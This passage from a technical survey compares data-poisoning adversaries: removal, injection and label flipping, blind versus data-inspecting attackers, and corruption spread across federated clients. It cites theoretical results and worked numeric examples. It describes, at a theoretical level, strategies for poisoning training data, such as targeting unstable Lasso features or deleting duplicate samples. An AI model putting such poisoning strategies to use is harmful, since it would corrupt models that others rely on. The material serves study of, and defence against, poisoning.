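| 1 | 1/2 − 10ε | 1/2 |
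| 2 | 1/2 + 8ε | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2ε | 0 |

The value 3 is rare but very informative because, before corruption, it occurs only under *P*. A removal adversary can delete about half of the 3s, but it cannot create any under *Q*, so a single 3 proves that the data came from *P*. An injection adversary can make 3 appear under *Q* with frequency ε, but it cannot reduce the frequency of about 2ε under *P*, so the learner can tell *P* from *Q* by counting the 3s. In both cases the learner needs on the order of 1/ε points.

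A combined adversary deletes half of the 3s under *P* and adds the same share of 3s under *Q*. The frequency of 3 is then ε in both cases, so it doesn't help the learner distinguish *P* from *Q*. The learner has to rely on the small differences in the frequencies of 1 and 2, which requires on the order of 1/ε² points.

The number of points needed is proportional to 1/*H*², where *H*² is the squared *Hellinger distance* between the two corrupted distributions that are hardest to tell apart. To calculate it, take the difference between the square roots of the two probabilities of each value, square it, and add up the results. For the example above, 1/*H*² is approximately:

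| ε | Clean data | Removal | Injection | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 35 | 56 | 110 | 150 |
| 0.01 percent | 5,000 | 9,900 | 56,000 | 1.6 million |

The difference between the orders 1/ε and 1/ε² becomes large only at small budgets. With a budget of 1 percent, the test needs less than 1.5 times the resources against the combined adversary that it needs against the injection adversary, but with a budget of 0.01 percent the ratio is nearly 30.

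Doubling the budget removes the difference here too. With a budget of about 2ε, an injection adversary can make 3 as common under *Q* as under *P*, and a removal adversary can delete every 3 under *P*. Either way, the learner again needs on the order of 1/ε² points. This agrees with the factor of about two in the general theorem of Vallinayagam and colleagues, described earlier.

Doubling a one-sided adversary's budget does not always let it imitate the combined attack. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct cases in which neither one-sided adversary can produce the combined adversary's worst distributions with any fixed multiple of its budget. The number of points needed is still comparable, even though the corrupted data look different.

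There are also limits on how much any of the attacks can increase the number of points needed. If ε is at most a quarter of the total variation distance *t* between the clean distributions, that number is always between order 1/*t* and order 1/*t*². If ε is at most a ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between the clean distributions, no attack raises the number by more than a constant factor. For the distributions in the example with ε = 1 percent, that threshold is about 0.3 percent.

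### The lowest possible error in classification

For classifiers, the injection adversary most closely resembles malicious noise, where the examples to corrupt are chosen at random. The combined adversary most closely resembles nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. In both cases, the noise rate η is the share of corrupted examples.

Until recently, the standard results assumed a *deterministic* classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same input. The lowest error it can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. To see the worst case for nasty noise, suppose one image makes up 20 percent of the data, and the only uncertainty is whether its correct label is "cat" or "dog". With η = 10 percent, the adversary relabels half of the copies. The learner then sees equal numbers of each label, whichever label is correct, and if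 it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 20 percent of the data.

Under malicious noise, the adversary cannot choose to replace the copies of that image. It can at best add mislabeled copies until there are as many as there are genuine ones. With η = 10 percent, this works for an image that makes up 11.1 percent of the clean data, because its genuine copies then make up 10 percent of the corrupted sample.

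A learner that answers "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time would halve the error in both examples. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, determines how much such *randomised* classifiers can achieve in general:

| Lowest guaranteed error | Malicious noise | Nasty noise | Changed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic classifier | η/(1 − η) | 2η | 2η |
| Randomised classifier | η/(2(1 − η)) | 1.5η | η |
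| Deterministic, η = 10 percent | 11.1 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Randomised, η = 10 percent | 5.6 percent | 15 percent | 10 percent |

The figures apply when the learner must succeed for every distribution of inputs. Randomisation halves the error under malicious noise but reduces it by only a quarter under nasty noise. If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, or has a clean sample of unlabelled inputs, the figure for nasty noise also falls to η, or 10 percent.

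If an adversary adds 2*k* false examples to *n* genuine ones, the malicious-noise formulas give a minimum error of 2ε for deterministic classifiers and ε for randomised ones. Replacing *k* examples involves the same number of edits, *k* removals and *k* additions, and gives minimum errors of 2ε and 1.5ε. For deterministic classifiers, nasty noise is therefore harder to defend against only because it involves more edits. For randomised classifiers, it also adds 0.5ε of error that more edits do not explain. This extra error disappears when the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, which suggests that it comes from removed inputs whose absence the learner cannot detect.

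The 2η limit for deterministic classifiers depends on single inputs that occur very often, like the image in the example. Blanc shows that when no single input occurs often, one can turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one with nearly the same error. The new learners need a number of examples proportional to the complexity of the set of possible classifiers. Most run fast if given a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a dataset, though for many problems that routine is slow. The learner that uses a known distribution has no such fast version.

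### When the learner must also be fast

Whether nasty noise is harder for fast algorithms depends on what the learner knows about the inputs. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that if a fast algorithm can learn under malicious noise for every distribution of inputs, another fast algorithm can learn under nasty noise at the same noise rate η. If the original algorithm has error τ, the new one has an error of about τ(1 − η) + η. When η is 10 percent, the optimal error of 11.1 percent under malicious noise becomes 20 percent under nasty noise for deterministic classifiers, and 5.6 percent becomes 15 percent for randomised ones. Both results match the limits in the table, so the conversion adds essentially no avoidable error.

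The result is the reverse when the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues construct problems that a fast algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no fast algorithm exceeds 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at a rate of η/100. The same holds with any number in place of 100. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

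The construction uses contradictory examples. If the same input appears once with the label "cat" and once with "dog", at least one label must be false, which gives the learner information about where the adversary has been active. A nasty adversary can avoid this contradiction by deleting the genuine example before adding the false one.

For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. Suppose such an algorithm receives several copies of an image labeled "cat". Adding a copy labeled "dog" cancels one of them, which has the same effect as deleting it. An adversary that can only add examples can therefore imitate a replacement by adding two examples, one to cancel the genuine example and one to supply the false one. Blanc and colleagues prove that any fast algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates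 nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no such conversion works in general above η/2.

Losing both guarantees can therefore matter far more than the number of edits. But the problems with an unlimited gap are artificial, built from pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes, and nobody has shown that a practical learning task behaves this way. The gap disappears with unlimited computing time, because a learner can then achieve an error proportional to η under both kinds of noise whenever the problem can be learned from clean data.

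### Label flipping is a combined attack

Flipping a label is a removal followed by an injection, because a training example is a pair of an input and a label. An attacker who changes the label of a picture from "cat" to "dog" deletes the true pair and adds a false one, even though the picture stays the same. If a client flips two of its ten labels, the total variation distance from the clean data is 0.2, the same as for any other replacement of two points.

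As in the earlier example of voting classifiers, an adversary that can only inject points needs twice the budget to change a majority as one that can also remove them, because the genuine examples still count.

Label flipping is also hard to detect. It changes neither the number of examples nor the pictures, so a check that ignores the labels cannot find it. If the attacker relabels equal numbers of dogs and cats, the number of examples in each class stays the same too. But the attacker cannot remove or invent inputs, which is why a randomised classifier can limit the error to η, compared with 1.5η under nasty noise.

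In federated experiments, label flipping has done much less damage than these limits allow. In the 2024 BadSampler tests by Liu and colleagues, the adversary controlled a tenth of the clients, and flipping labels lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points under plain averaging and almost not at all under the robust rules. If those clients flipped all their labels, this was a combined attack on about 10 percent of the data. In theory, such an attack could cause 20 percent error in the worst case, even on problems that are otherwise perfectly learnable.

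The experiment and the theory measure different things because the theoretical adversary knows the learner's weak point and concentrates its whole budget there, whereas a standard label-flipping attack follows a fixed recipe. In the experiment, the honest clients also hold many similar pictures with correct labels. Under plain averaging, BadSampler reduced accuracy about ten times as much as label flipping did, even though it used only genuine, correctly labelled images. A weaker adversary can thus do more harm than a stronger one if its strategy is better, so withstanding label flipping is only weak evidence that a defence is robust to combined corruption.

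## Deciding whether the adversary can inspect the data

An adversary has to know which two of ten points are the largest in order to delete them, but it can lower the mean by adding two zeros without knowing the other points' values. A threat model therefore has to specify what the adversary sees as well as what it may change, and all three adversaries come in two versions. An *inspecting* adversary sees the sample before choosing its corruption. A *blind* adversary may know the distribution of the genuine points and every detail of the learning algorithm, but it must commit to its corruption before the sample is drawn.

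Theorists usually call the two versions adaptive and oblivious. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) call them data-aware and data-oblivious, and mention an earlier paper that uses "blind" for attackers who don't even know the distribution.

The adversary in Huber's model is a blind injector. A blind remover picks a region that holds a share ε of the distribution, and the learner receives only points from outside it. In a large population distributed like the ten-point dataset, that region could be the values 7 and 8. If the blind remover censors a sample of ten from that population, it can't control exactly how many points it deletes, because the number of 7s and 8s varies. About 11 percent of such samples contain none, and 12 percent contain four or more. An inspecting remover deletes exactly the two largest points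 from every sample.

In large samples this difference nearly disappears. Among 10,000 points, the share of 7s and 8s lies between 19 and 21 percent about 99 times in 100. Seeing the points also hardly helps an adversary lower the mean of a large sample. A remover that cuts off the top tenth of a normal distribution without seeing the sample lowers the mean as much as one that inspects the sample and deletes its top tenth.

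Some adversaries, such as the one in malicious noise, fall in between. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies one that fixes all its false points in advance, so it can coordinate them with each other but not with the genuine points.

### An algorithm that a few edits can control

Blanc and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on whether the adversary can inspect the data. The data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and an algorithm accepts if the number of 1s is divisible by 100. On clean data, the number of 1s is usually within 100 of 5,000, and the algorithm accepts about 1 percent of the time.

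A blind adversary with a budget of 1 percent can change the probability of a 1 to any value between 0.49 and 0.51. This shifts the mean count by up to 100, but the count still varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 50. The count's last two digits remain almost perfectly random, so the algorithm still accepts about 1 percent of the time.

An adversary that can inspect the data first counts the 1s. If there are 5,037, it changes 37 of them to 0 and the algorithm accepts. It needs at most 50 edits, half its budget, to force acceptance and at most one to force rejection. A removal adversary could instead delete 37 of the 1s, and an injection adversary could add 63 more.

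This algorithm has no practical use, but it shows that an algorithm can withstand a blind adversary and still fail against one that inspects the data. It might still be possible to replace such an algorithm with another that does the same job and withstands both adversaries.

### Algorithms that use only averages

Blanc and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms need almost no change. The learner computes each average from the sample and rounds it to a multiple of the permitted error τ. For a fixed failure probability, estimating *k* averages requires on the order of *k* log(1/τ)/τ² points, the same order as with clean data. Under removal, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)², which is 1.56 when the budget is 20 percent.

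The proof starts with one average and the highest value an inspecting adversary can push it to. That value depends on the sample, but replacing one genuine point with another changes it by at most a constant divided by *n*, so in a large sample it is almost always close to its expected value. A blind adversary can also reach that expected value. It simulates a sample, corrupts it as the inspecting adversary would, and passes on one randomly chosen point. Repeating this for every point the learner requests gives independent draws from a single distribution that stays within the budget.

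With several averages, an adversary that inspects the data might try to produce a combination of answers that no blind adversary could. Any such combination would make some weighted sum of the averages too large, so the argument for a single average also rules it out.

The divisibility test falls outside this class because rounding the share of 1s to the nearest 0.01 reveals the count only to the nearest 100, which hides the last two digits. Blanc and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, every algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be expressed through averages. This helps explain why researchers in robust statistics had long treated the distinction between blind and inspecting adversaries as unimportant.

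### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

For algorithms that use more than averages, Blanc and colleagues proposed a simple conversion. They proved that it works for all algorithms under injection, and that if any conversion works for some other kind of corruption, this one does too, with roughly the square of the number of points. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, extended the result to all types of corruption, including removal, replacement and changed labels. The conversion has four steps:

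1. Take an algorithm that works on *n* points against a blind adversary.
2. Collect a much larger sample of *m* points, which the inspecting adversary may read and corrupt within its budget.
3. After the corruption, choose *n* of the *m* points at random.
4. Run the original algorithm on the chosen points and ignore the rest.

In the coin example, suppose the learner collects a million tosses and tests a random 10,000 of them. The adversary can set the total number of 1s exactly, but the count in the random subsample again has a standard deviation of about 50. The adversary therefore can't control the last two digits of that count, and the algorithm accepts about 1 percent of the time. Subsampling prevents the adversary from fitting its edits to the particular points that the algorithm will use, but about 1 percent of those points are still false.

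The general proof must handle an adversary whose edits make the points depend on each other. Blanc and Valiant illustrate this with coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and a budget of one half. The inspecting adversary finds the more common value and changes the other tosses to match. A random pair from the result is 0, 0 half the time and 1, 1 half the time. A blind adversary can produce the same result if it first picks "all 0s" or "all 1s" at random, but not if it uses one fixed distribution, because its points would then be independent.

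Blanc and Valiant show that something similar always holds. If we reveal a moderate number of randomly chosen points from the corrupted sample, the points in a small subsample become nearly independent given the revealed points. The subsample therefore looks like data from a blind adversary that chooses its distribution at random. At least one of these distributions must do as much harm as the average, so choosing at random gives the adversary no advantage over the best fixed attack.

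The guarantee requires a sample of order

*m* = *n*⁴ (log *v*)²/γ⁴

Here γ is the permitted difference between the two adversaries' chances of causing any outcome, and *v* is the number of values the adversary can turn one point into. Under removal, *v* is 2, because each point either stays or becomes a blank. Under injection or replacement, *v* is the number of possible data points, so its logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to describe one point.

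These numbers are far too large to use in practice. For removal with *n* = 100 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 billion points, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The coin example needed only 100 times as many points as the original test, so the bound may be very pessimistic for a particular algorithm. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try subsampling even when they can't tell which adversary they face.

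For some tasks, the equivalence requires far fewer extra points. When a test has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data, Vallinayagam and colleagues show that withstanding an inspecting adversary with budget ε takes at most a constant factor more points than withstanding a blind one with a slightly larger budget, such as 1.01ε. This holds for removal, injection and the combined attack. The increase in budget can matter, though, because of the instability in ε described earlier.

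### Deleting every duplicate

Blanc and Valiant also prove that the larger sample is sometimes necessary, using a removal adversary with a budget of one half. The learner knows that all the values that can occur are equally likely and has to judge whether there are, say, 10,000 of them or a million.

A learner that receives 300 points can look for a repeated value. With 10,000 possible values, about 99 percent of samples contain a repeat, because 300 points form nearly 45,000 pairs, any of which can match. With a million possible values, the chance of a repeat stays below about 9 percent even if a blind remover discards half of the distribution.

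A remover that can inspect the data sees 600 points and deletes 300. If there are 10,000 values, the 600 points typically contain only about 18 repeats, so the remover deletes those and enough others to reach its limit. The learner receives 300 different values, as it would if there were a million values. Unless the learner knows in advance which values are in use, it can't tell the two cases apart from the sample. The adversary can delete every repeat until the learner receives about 8,000 points. Beyond that, more than half of the original points are repeats.

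In general, the learner needs on the order of √*v* points against an adversary that removes points without seeing them, and on the order of *v* against one that inspects them first, where *v* is now the number of values in use. Both adversaries have the same budget and can make the same changes, so the difference comes entirely from whether the adversary can see which points match.

### Testing whether a mean is zero

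Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a more standard problem. Each point has *d* independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and the learner must decide whether their mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. With clean data, the learner can add up the points and check whether the sum is unusually long. This takes on the order of √*d*/α² points, far fewer than the *d*/α² needed to estimate the mean to within α.

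Up to logarithmic factors, and for budgets well below α, the numbers needed under corruption are:

- Against an inspecting adversary, the larger of √*d*/α² and *d*ε²/α⁴. This result follows from earlier work by Shyam Narayanan.
- Against a blind adversary, the largest of √*d*/α², *d*ε³/α⁴ and a third term, which is the smaller of *d*ε/α² and (*d*ε)^(2/3)/α^(8/3).

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

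| Coordinates | Clean data | Blind adversary | Inspecting adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 215,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 million | 4.6 million | 100 million |

The inspecting adversary gains from knowing the direction of the genuine points' sum. A blind adversary must choose its false points before that sum exists, so they will typically be almost perpendicular to it, as unrelated directions are in a space with many coordinates. With a million coordinates, the cosine of the angle between two such directions is typically about 0.001. An inspecting adversary can add up the genuine points first, then aim its false points in the same direction to make the total longer or in the opposite direction to make it shorter.

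To escape detection, the adversary's points must align with the sum no more closely than the most aligned genuine points do. The adversary can therefore change the sum's squared length by at most about ε*n*^(3/2)√*d*. A true mean at distance α adds about α²*n*² to the squared length, so the adversary can hide or fake that signal until α²*n*² exceeds ε*n*^(3/2)√*d*. This happens when *n* exceeds about *d*ε²/α⁴, the term in the formula above.

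A defence that relies on the adversary being unable to see the data must also keep the genuine points independent of the false ones. Most filters look at the whole sample and then discard suspicious points, which can break this independence if they discard some genuine points because of where the false ones lie. Canonne and colleagues therefore split the sample at random, use one half to find suspicious directions, and discard points only from the other half. They set the threshold so high that the filter almost never rejects a genuine point.

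The inspecting adversary can create the same gap by only adding points, so the gap does not depend on deletion. It does seem to depend on the tester having unlimited computing time. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that needs about *d*ε²/α⁴ points against an inspecting adversary, and evidence that fast tests need as many even against Huber's blind one. Their lower bound covers a broad class of efficient algorithms, but not all. Keeping the data secret therefore probably doesn't reduce the number of points a server needs for this task if it must finish in reasonable time. Estimating the mean, rather than testing it, takes the same order of points against either adversary, even with unlimited computing time.

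### Finding the feature that is easiest to tip

Deng and colleagues study *Lasso*, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Analysts use it to select relevant features, such as genes associated with a disease. Their adversary adds *k* points of limited size and wins if the set of selected features changes. A drug company, for example, might want an irrelevant gene to appear important. The blind adversary submits its points before the sample is drawn, while the inspecting adversary submits them afterwards.

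The construction contains very many irrelevant features. By chance, an irrelevant feature sometimes correlates with the outcome so strongly in a particular sample that *k* false points are enough to get it selected. Suppose each of 500,000 irrelevant features has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being this unstable. A typical sample will then contain about ten unstable features, and an adversary that can inspect the data only has to find one. A blind adversary has to guess which features are unstable, and any one guess will almost always be wrong. It also can't target many features at once, because its points have limited size.

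Deng and colleagues can make the difference as large as they like by increasing the number of features. For any *k*, there are settings in which a blind adversary succeeds at most 1 percent of the time and one that inspects the data succeeds at least 99 percent of the time.

In the experiments, every attacker added the same kind of point, with a 1 in the target feature, 0 in all the others and an outcome of 1. The attackers differed only in how much of the data they could use to choose the target. On artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the blind attacker needed many more false points than the fully informed one. The pattern was similar on two genetic datasets, one of 171 patients and 5,748 genes and the other of 187 smokers and 19,993 genes. Even an attacker who saw half of the records in these datasets could not identify the most unstable feature. On images of handwritten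 digits, which contain less noise, attackers needed to see much less of the data before it helped them.

Deng and colleagues conclude that keeping training data secret can be a real defence. The attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution, so the secret data works more like a cryptographic key than a hidden design. Blanc and Valiant conclude nearly the opposite from their theorem. They argue that private data offers little more robustness than public data.

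### Why both conclusions can be true

The equivalence theorem allows the learner to collect more data and change its algorithm, whereas Deng and colleagues keep the algorithm and dataset size fixed. Blanc and colleagues point out that Lasso would withstand the inspecting attack if it ran on a random subsample. For 300 rows, however, *n*⁴ is already 8.1 billion, and with 500,000 features, even one bit per feature multiplies this by about 350,000 under their bound for injection. A study with 171 patients can't collect that much data, so keeping its data secret from the adversary matters.

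The theorem also counts any polynomial increase as equivalence. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a task is possible at all, but it covers the difference between 4.6 million and 100 million points in the mean test. The known gaps vary widely:

| Problem | Points needed against a blind adversary | Points needed against an inspecting adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a normal mean to within α | order *d*/α² | order *d*/α² |
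| Testing a normal mean, in suitable settings | *n* | about *n*^(4/3) |
| Judging how many of *v* values are in use, under removal | order √*v* | order *v* |
| Learning a certain family of distributions, under injection | a finite number | no number is enough |

The last row comes from Lechner and colleagues. Every family of distributions that is learnable from clean data remains learnable against a blind injector, but they construct one such family that is not learnable against an inspecting injector. Where a remover could make samples from two distributions look alike by deleting points from one, their injector adds the corresponding points to the other. This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because the sample size in the theorem grows with the logarithm of the number of possible data values. The data in their example can take infinitely many values, so the theorem gives no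 finite bound here.

### Questions about a particular system

If the answers below are uncertain, assuming that the adversary can inspect the data is safer. A guarantee against an inspecting adversary also covers a blind one, apart from a small allowance in the budget. A blind adversary that stays within its budget on average will exceed it in some samples, but Blanc and Valiant show that undoing at most 5√*n* of its changes, on average, brings it back within budget for a sample of *n* points. For a million points, that is at most 0.5 percent of them.

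- **Does the adversary act before or after collection?** Someone who plants false pages on the web before a company gathers its training data is blind to whatever else the company will collect. Someone who breaks into the finished database can inspect everything. If the data come from public pages, though, the attacker may be able to collect most of the same pages and predict the sample.
- **Can it read local storage on the clients it controls?** Malicious software that can only submit records through an app is blind even to the phone's own data. The attack in BadSampler, by contrast, has to read a client's images to find the hard ones. A remover that knows the distribution can do without a view of the other clients, since it can delete everything above a fixed value wherever it has access.
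- **What can it learn about the other clients?** Deng and colleagues note that when participants train a model through a secure cryptographic protocol, each sees only its own data. In ordinary federated learning, however, an adversary can compare two successive models that the server sends out and recover the average update of the round between them. That is close to what the attack on the mean test requires, especially if the same clients take part again with the same data.
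- **How many features are there for each data point?** With many noisy features and few records, chance creates weak spots that only an inspecting adversary can find. If the learner has plenty of data and relies on averages, the two adversaries can do almost the same damage.
- **Can the server choose a random subsample after the corruption is final?** Subsampling works only if the adversary cannot predict the choice or react to it. A phone knows when the server has selected it for a round, so a compromised phone can wait until then to alter its data. A server that stores encrypted uploads and later draws from them at random doesn't give the adversary that chance.

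An adversary may also inspect the data before deciding which clients to compromise, which depends on how it can divide its budget among them.

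## Dividing the corruption budget among clients

Suppose 20 clients each hold 100 points from a standard normal distribution, and an adversary may corrupt 10 percent of the data, or 200 points. Each client reports the mean of its points, and the server takes the median of the 20 reports. The adversary could corrupt every point in two clients or ten points in every client.

The mean of 100 such points has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the reports normally lie close to 0. Suppose the adversary takes over the two clients with the highest means and makes them report values far below the rest. The median then drops two places in the original ranking of client means, from the 50 percent point to about the 40 percent point. In a normal distribution these points are 0.253 standard deviations apart, so the median falls by 0.253 × 0.1 = 0.025, slightly less than its ordinary random error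 of about 0.028.

Now suppose the adversary deletes the ten largest points in every client. Each client's mean falls by about 0.195, the shift calculated earlier for a normal distribution that loses its top tenth, and the median of the means falls by the same amount. Because the means all shift together, their standard deviation is still about 0.10, and comparing them does not reveal the deletions.

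The adversary can also choose a split between these two. In the middle rows of this table, it picks the affected clients without looking at their data:

| How the adversary spends 200 points | Shift in each affected client's mean | Shift in the median of the 20 means |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces all points in the two highest clients | as large as it likes | 0.025 |
| Deletes the top 40 points in 5 clients | 0.644 | 0.043 |
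| Deletes the top 20 points in 10 clients | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| Deletes the top 10 points in all 20 clients | 0.195 | 0.195 |

With ten affected clients, the reports form two equal-sized groups about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The server can detect that something is wrong, but it can't use a majority vote to identify which half is uncorrupted.

The ranking depends on how the server combines the reports. Under plain averaging, two clients that each report −4 would lower the result by 0.4, twice as much as the deletions across all clients would. But those two reports would lie 40 standard deviations from the others, so even a crude check would catch them.

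### Whole clients: learning from untrusted batches

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies the case in which each client is either honest or entirely corrupted. Each client supplies a batch of *m* points, and each point takes one of a finite number of values, such as the word a person types after a given phrase. A fraction ε of the clients are corrupted and may supply any data, even data chosen after seeing the honest batches. The server estimates how often each value occurs, and its error is the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions.

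If the server pools all the points and ignores which client sent them, it cannot guarantee an error below order ε, however much data it has. If it uses the batches, the best possible error is of order ε/√*m*, which shrinks as the batches grow even if the share of corrupted clients stays the same. Adding clients cannot reduce the error below this order, because Qiao and Valiant's lower bound holds for any number of clients.

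Coin tosses show where the √*m* comes from. Suppose the server must decide whether a coin lands heads 50 or 51 percent of the time, and each client reports *m* tosses. To make one coin look exactly like the other, an adversary must change the distribution of the number of heads per client. The share of clients it must corrupt is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

| Tosses per client | Difference in the expected number of heads | Standard deviation of that number | Share of clients the adversary must change |
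|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 8 percent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 68 percent |

With 100 times as many tosses, the difference between the coins grows 100-fold but the random variation grows only tenfold, so the difference is ten times easier to see.

In the 20-client example, if the adversary may replace any 200 of the 2,000 points, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.253, as shown earlier for combined corruption. If the adversary must replace whole clients, the median of client means moves by only 0.025, which is smaller by the same factor, here √100, or 10.

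If honest clients' distributions also differ, but each is within total variation distance ω of the target distribution, the best possible error is of order ω + ε/√*m*. Increasing the batch size *m* reduces only the second term. The same formula covers a blind adversary that deletes a tenth of the distribution in every client, since this has the same effect as honest clients with ω = 0.1. Even with very large batches, the server then cannot reduce the error below order 0.1.

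### The 2026 work on person-level data

Qiao and Valiant's two algorithms are slow. One takes time exponential in the number of possible values, because it separately estimates the total frequency of every subset of values. The other takes time exponential in the batch size. Two groups later found polynomial-time algorithms, and *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, October 2026) added one that can also keep each person's whole batch private.

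Their algorithm relies on how much the data varies between clients. If honest clients draw their points from the same distribution and a subset of the values has total frequency *p*, the share of a client's points in that subset has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Corrupted clients that shift the average share also raise the variance across clients, as false points did in the filter described earlier. The algorithm looks for a group of nearly all the clients in which, for every subset of values, the variance is no larger than it would be among honest clients. With 1,000 possible values there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check separately, so the algorithm uses a single matrix condition that can be checked efficiently.

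The error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)/*m*). Ignoring constants, this is 0.0021 for ε = 1 percent and *m* = 100, compared with an optimum of 0.001 and an error of 0.01 when the server pools the points. Kamath and colleagues also prove that once *m* is at least log(1/ε), statistical query algorithms with polynomial resources cannot in general achieve a smaller order of error.

This accuracy requires at least on the order of *d*/(ε² log(1/ε)) clients, where *d* is the number of possible values. For 1,000 values and ε = 1 percent, that is about two million clients. The batch size doesn't appear in this formula, because larger batches supply more data but also lower the target error.

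Person-level differential privacy means that replacing all of one person's data hardly changes the probability of any output. Robustness helps achieve this. The private version of the algorithm gives each possible answer a score, the smallest number of people it would have to discard for the remaining data to fit that answer. One person can change a score by at most 1, so the algorithm can protect privacy by choosing an answer at random, favouring low scores. For 1,000 values, batches of 100, a target error of 0.05 and a privacy parameter of 1, the formulas give about 7,000 people, compared with 4,000 without privacy, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

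The method would not detect the deletion of ten points from every client. It checks the variation between the client means, which this attack leaves almost unchanged in the 20-client example.

### Some points in every client

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, combine both ways of spending the budget in one model. Of *N* clients, the adversary controls *f* completely. In each of the others, it may replace *b* of the *m* points. The clients train a model by sending *gradients*, which tell the server how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, the measure of the model's errors. Up to a constant factor, the smallest excess loss that any algorithm can guarantee is

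(*f*/*N*) × ζ²/μ + (*b*/*m*) × σ²/μ

Here ζ² limits how much the gradients of honest clients differ from one another, σ² limits how much the gradients of single points differ within a client, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The same amount of corruption therefore does more harm when it is concentrated in whole clients than when it is scattered across points if ζ² is larger than σ², and the reverse is true if σ² is larger.

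When the model is a single number that estimates a mean, ζ² is the variance between client means, σ² is the variance within a client, and the excess loss is proportional to the squared error. In the 20-client example, ζ² is about 0.01 and σ² is 1. Ignoring constants, a 10 percent budget gives a squared error of 0.001 if the adversary uses it to corrupt whole clients and 0.1 if the adversary spreads it across all clients. The corresponding errors are about 0.03 and 0.3, which again differ by a factor of ten.

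The ranking reverses if the clients differ strongly. Suppose the clients are hospitals, and their patients' readings have a standard deviation of 1 within each hospital, while the hospital means have a standard deviation of 2. Corrupting a tenth of the hospitals then gives 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, while corrupting a tenth of the patients in every hospital gives only 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. Because honest hospitals already differ widely, a false hospital can pass for an unusual one. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that whole-client corruption is the stronger attack in practice, because real clients often differ a lot.

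The proof of the second term shows why extra clients can't help. Suppose every client has the same 100 points, 90 equal to 0 and ten equal to 3.18, and the adversary may have replaced ten of them. If the ten large values are false, the genuine mean is 0. If ten of the zeros are false, the genuine points are 80 zeros and ten values of 3.18, with a mean of 0.354 and a variance of 1. The server sees the same data in both cases, however many clients there are, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.177 in at least one case.

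The first term follows from the same argument applied to clients instead of points. If 18 clients agree and two differ, the server cannot determine whether the two are false or whether they are genuine and two of the 18 are false.

The algorithm that matches this bound needs protection at both the client and the server level. Each client processes the gradients of its own points before sending a result, and the server combines the results with a robust rule. The bound still holds if the *f* corrupted clients send arbitrary messages, but under this model, the remaining clients must run their part of the program correctly.

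### Clients with different corruption rates

A server may know that some sources are more reliable than others. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) gives each point its own known probability of being false. The adversary can choose the false values after seeing the genuine ones, but the points it corrupts are selected at random.

For data that lie within a distance *r* of the origin, the smallest squared error that an estimator can guarantee is, up to a constant,

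*r*² × (1/*N*(*t*) + *t*²)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of points whose corruption rate is at most *t*, and the server chooses *t* to make the result as small as possible. A higher *t* lets in more points but also more corruption. Suppose the server has 100 points with a corruption rate of 1 percent and 10,000 points with a rate of 20 percent. Using only the cleaner points gives 0.0101, and using everything gives 0.0401. The server should discard 99 percent of its data. If the rate of the larger group were 5 percent, using everything would give 0.0026, and it would be better to keep all the points.

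Discarding every point above the best threshold increases the error by at most a constant factor, and the same is true for normal data with one coordinate. With *d* coordinates, Chaudhuri and colleagues determine the best squared error only to within a factor of √*d*, so the less reliable points might still be useful there.

The formula also shows how much the server gains from knowing where the corruption is. If the server knows which two of the 20 clients are entirely false, it discards them and has 1,800 clean points, which gives 1/1,800, or about 0.0006. If each of the 2,000 points is instead false with probability 10 percent, the expected number of false points is the same, but the best value is 0.0105, about 19 times as large.

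In practice, the rates would have to be estimated from experience with each source. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that estimates correct to within a constant factor are enough. But a client's past reliability does not help once someone compromises that client. The model also assumes that points are corrupted independently, whereas an attacker who takes over a phone usually controls all of its data.

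### Choosing clients before or after seeing the data

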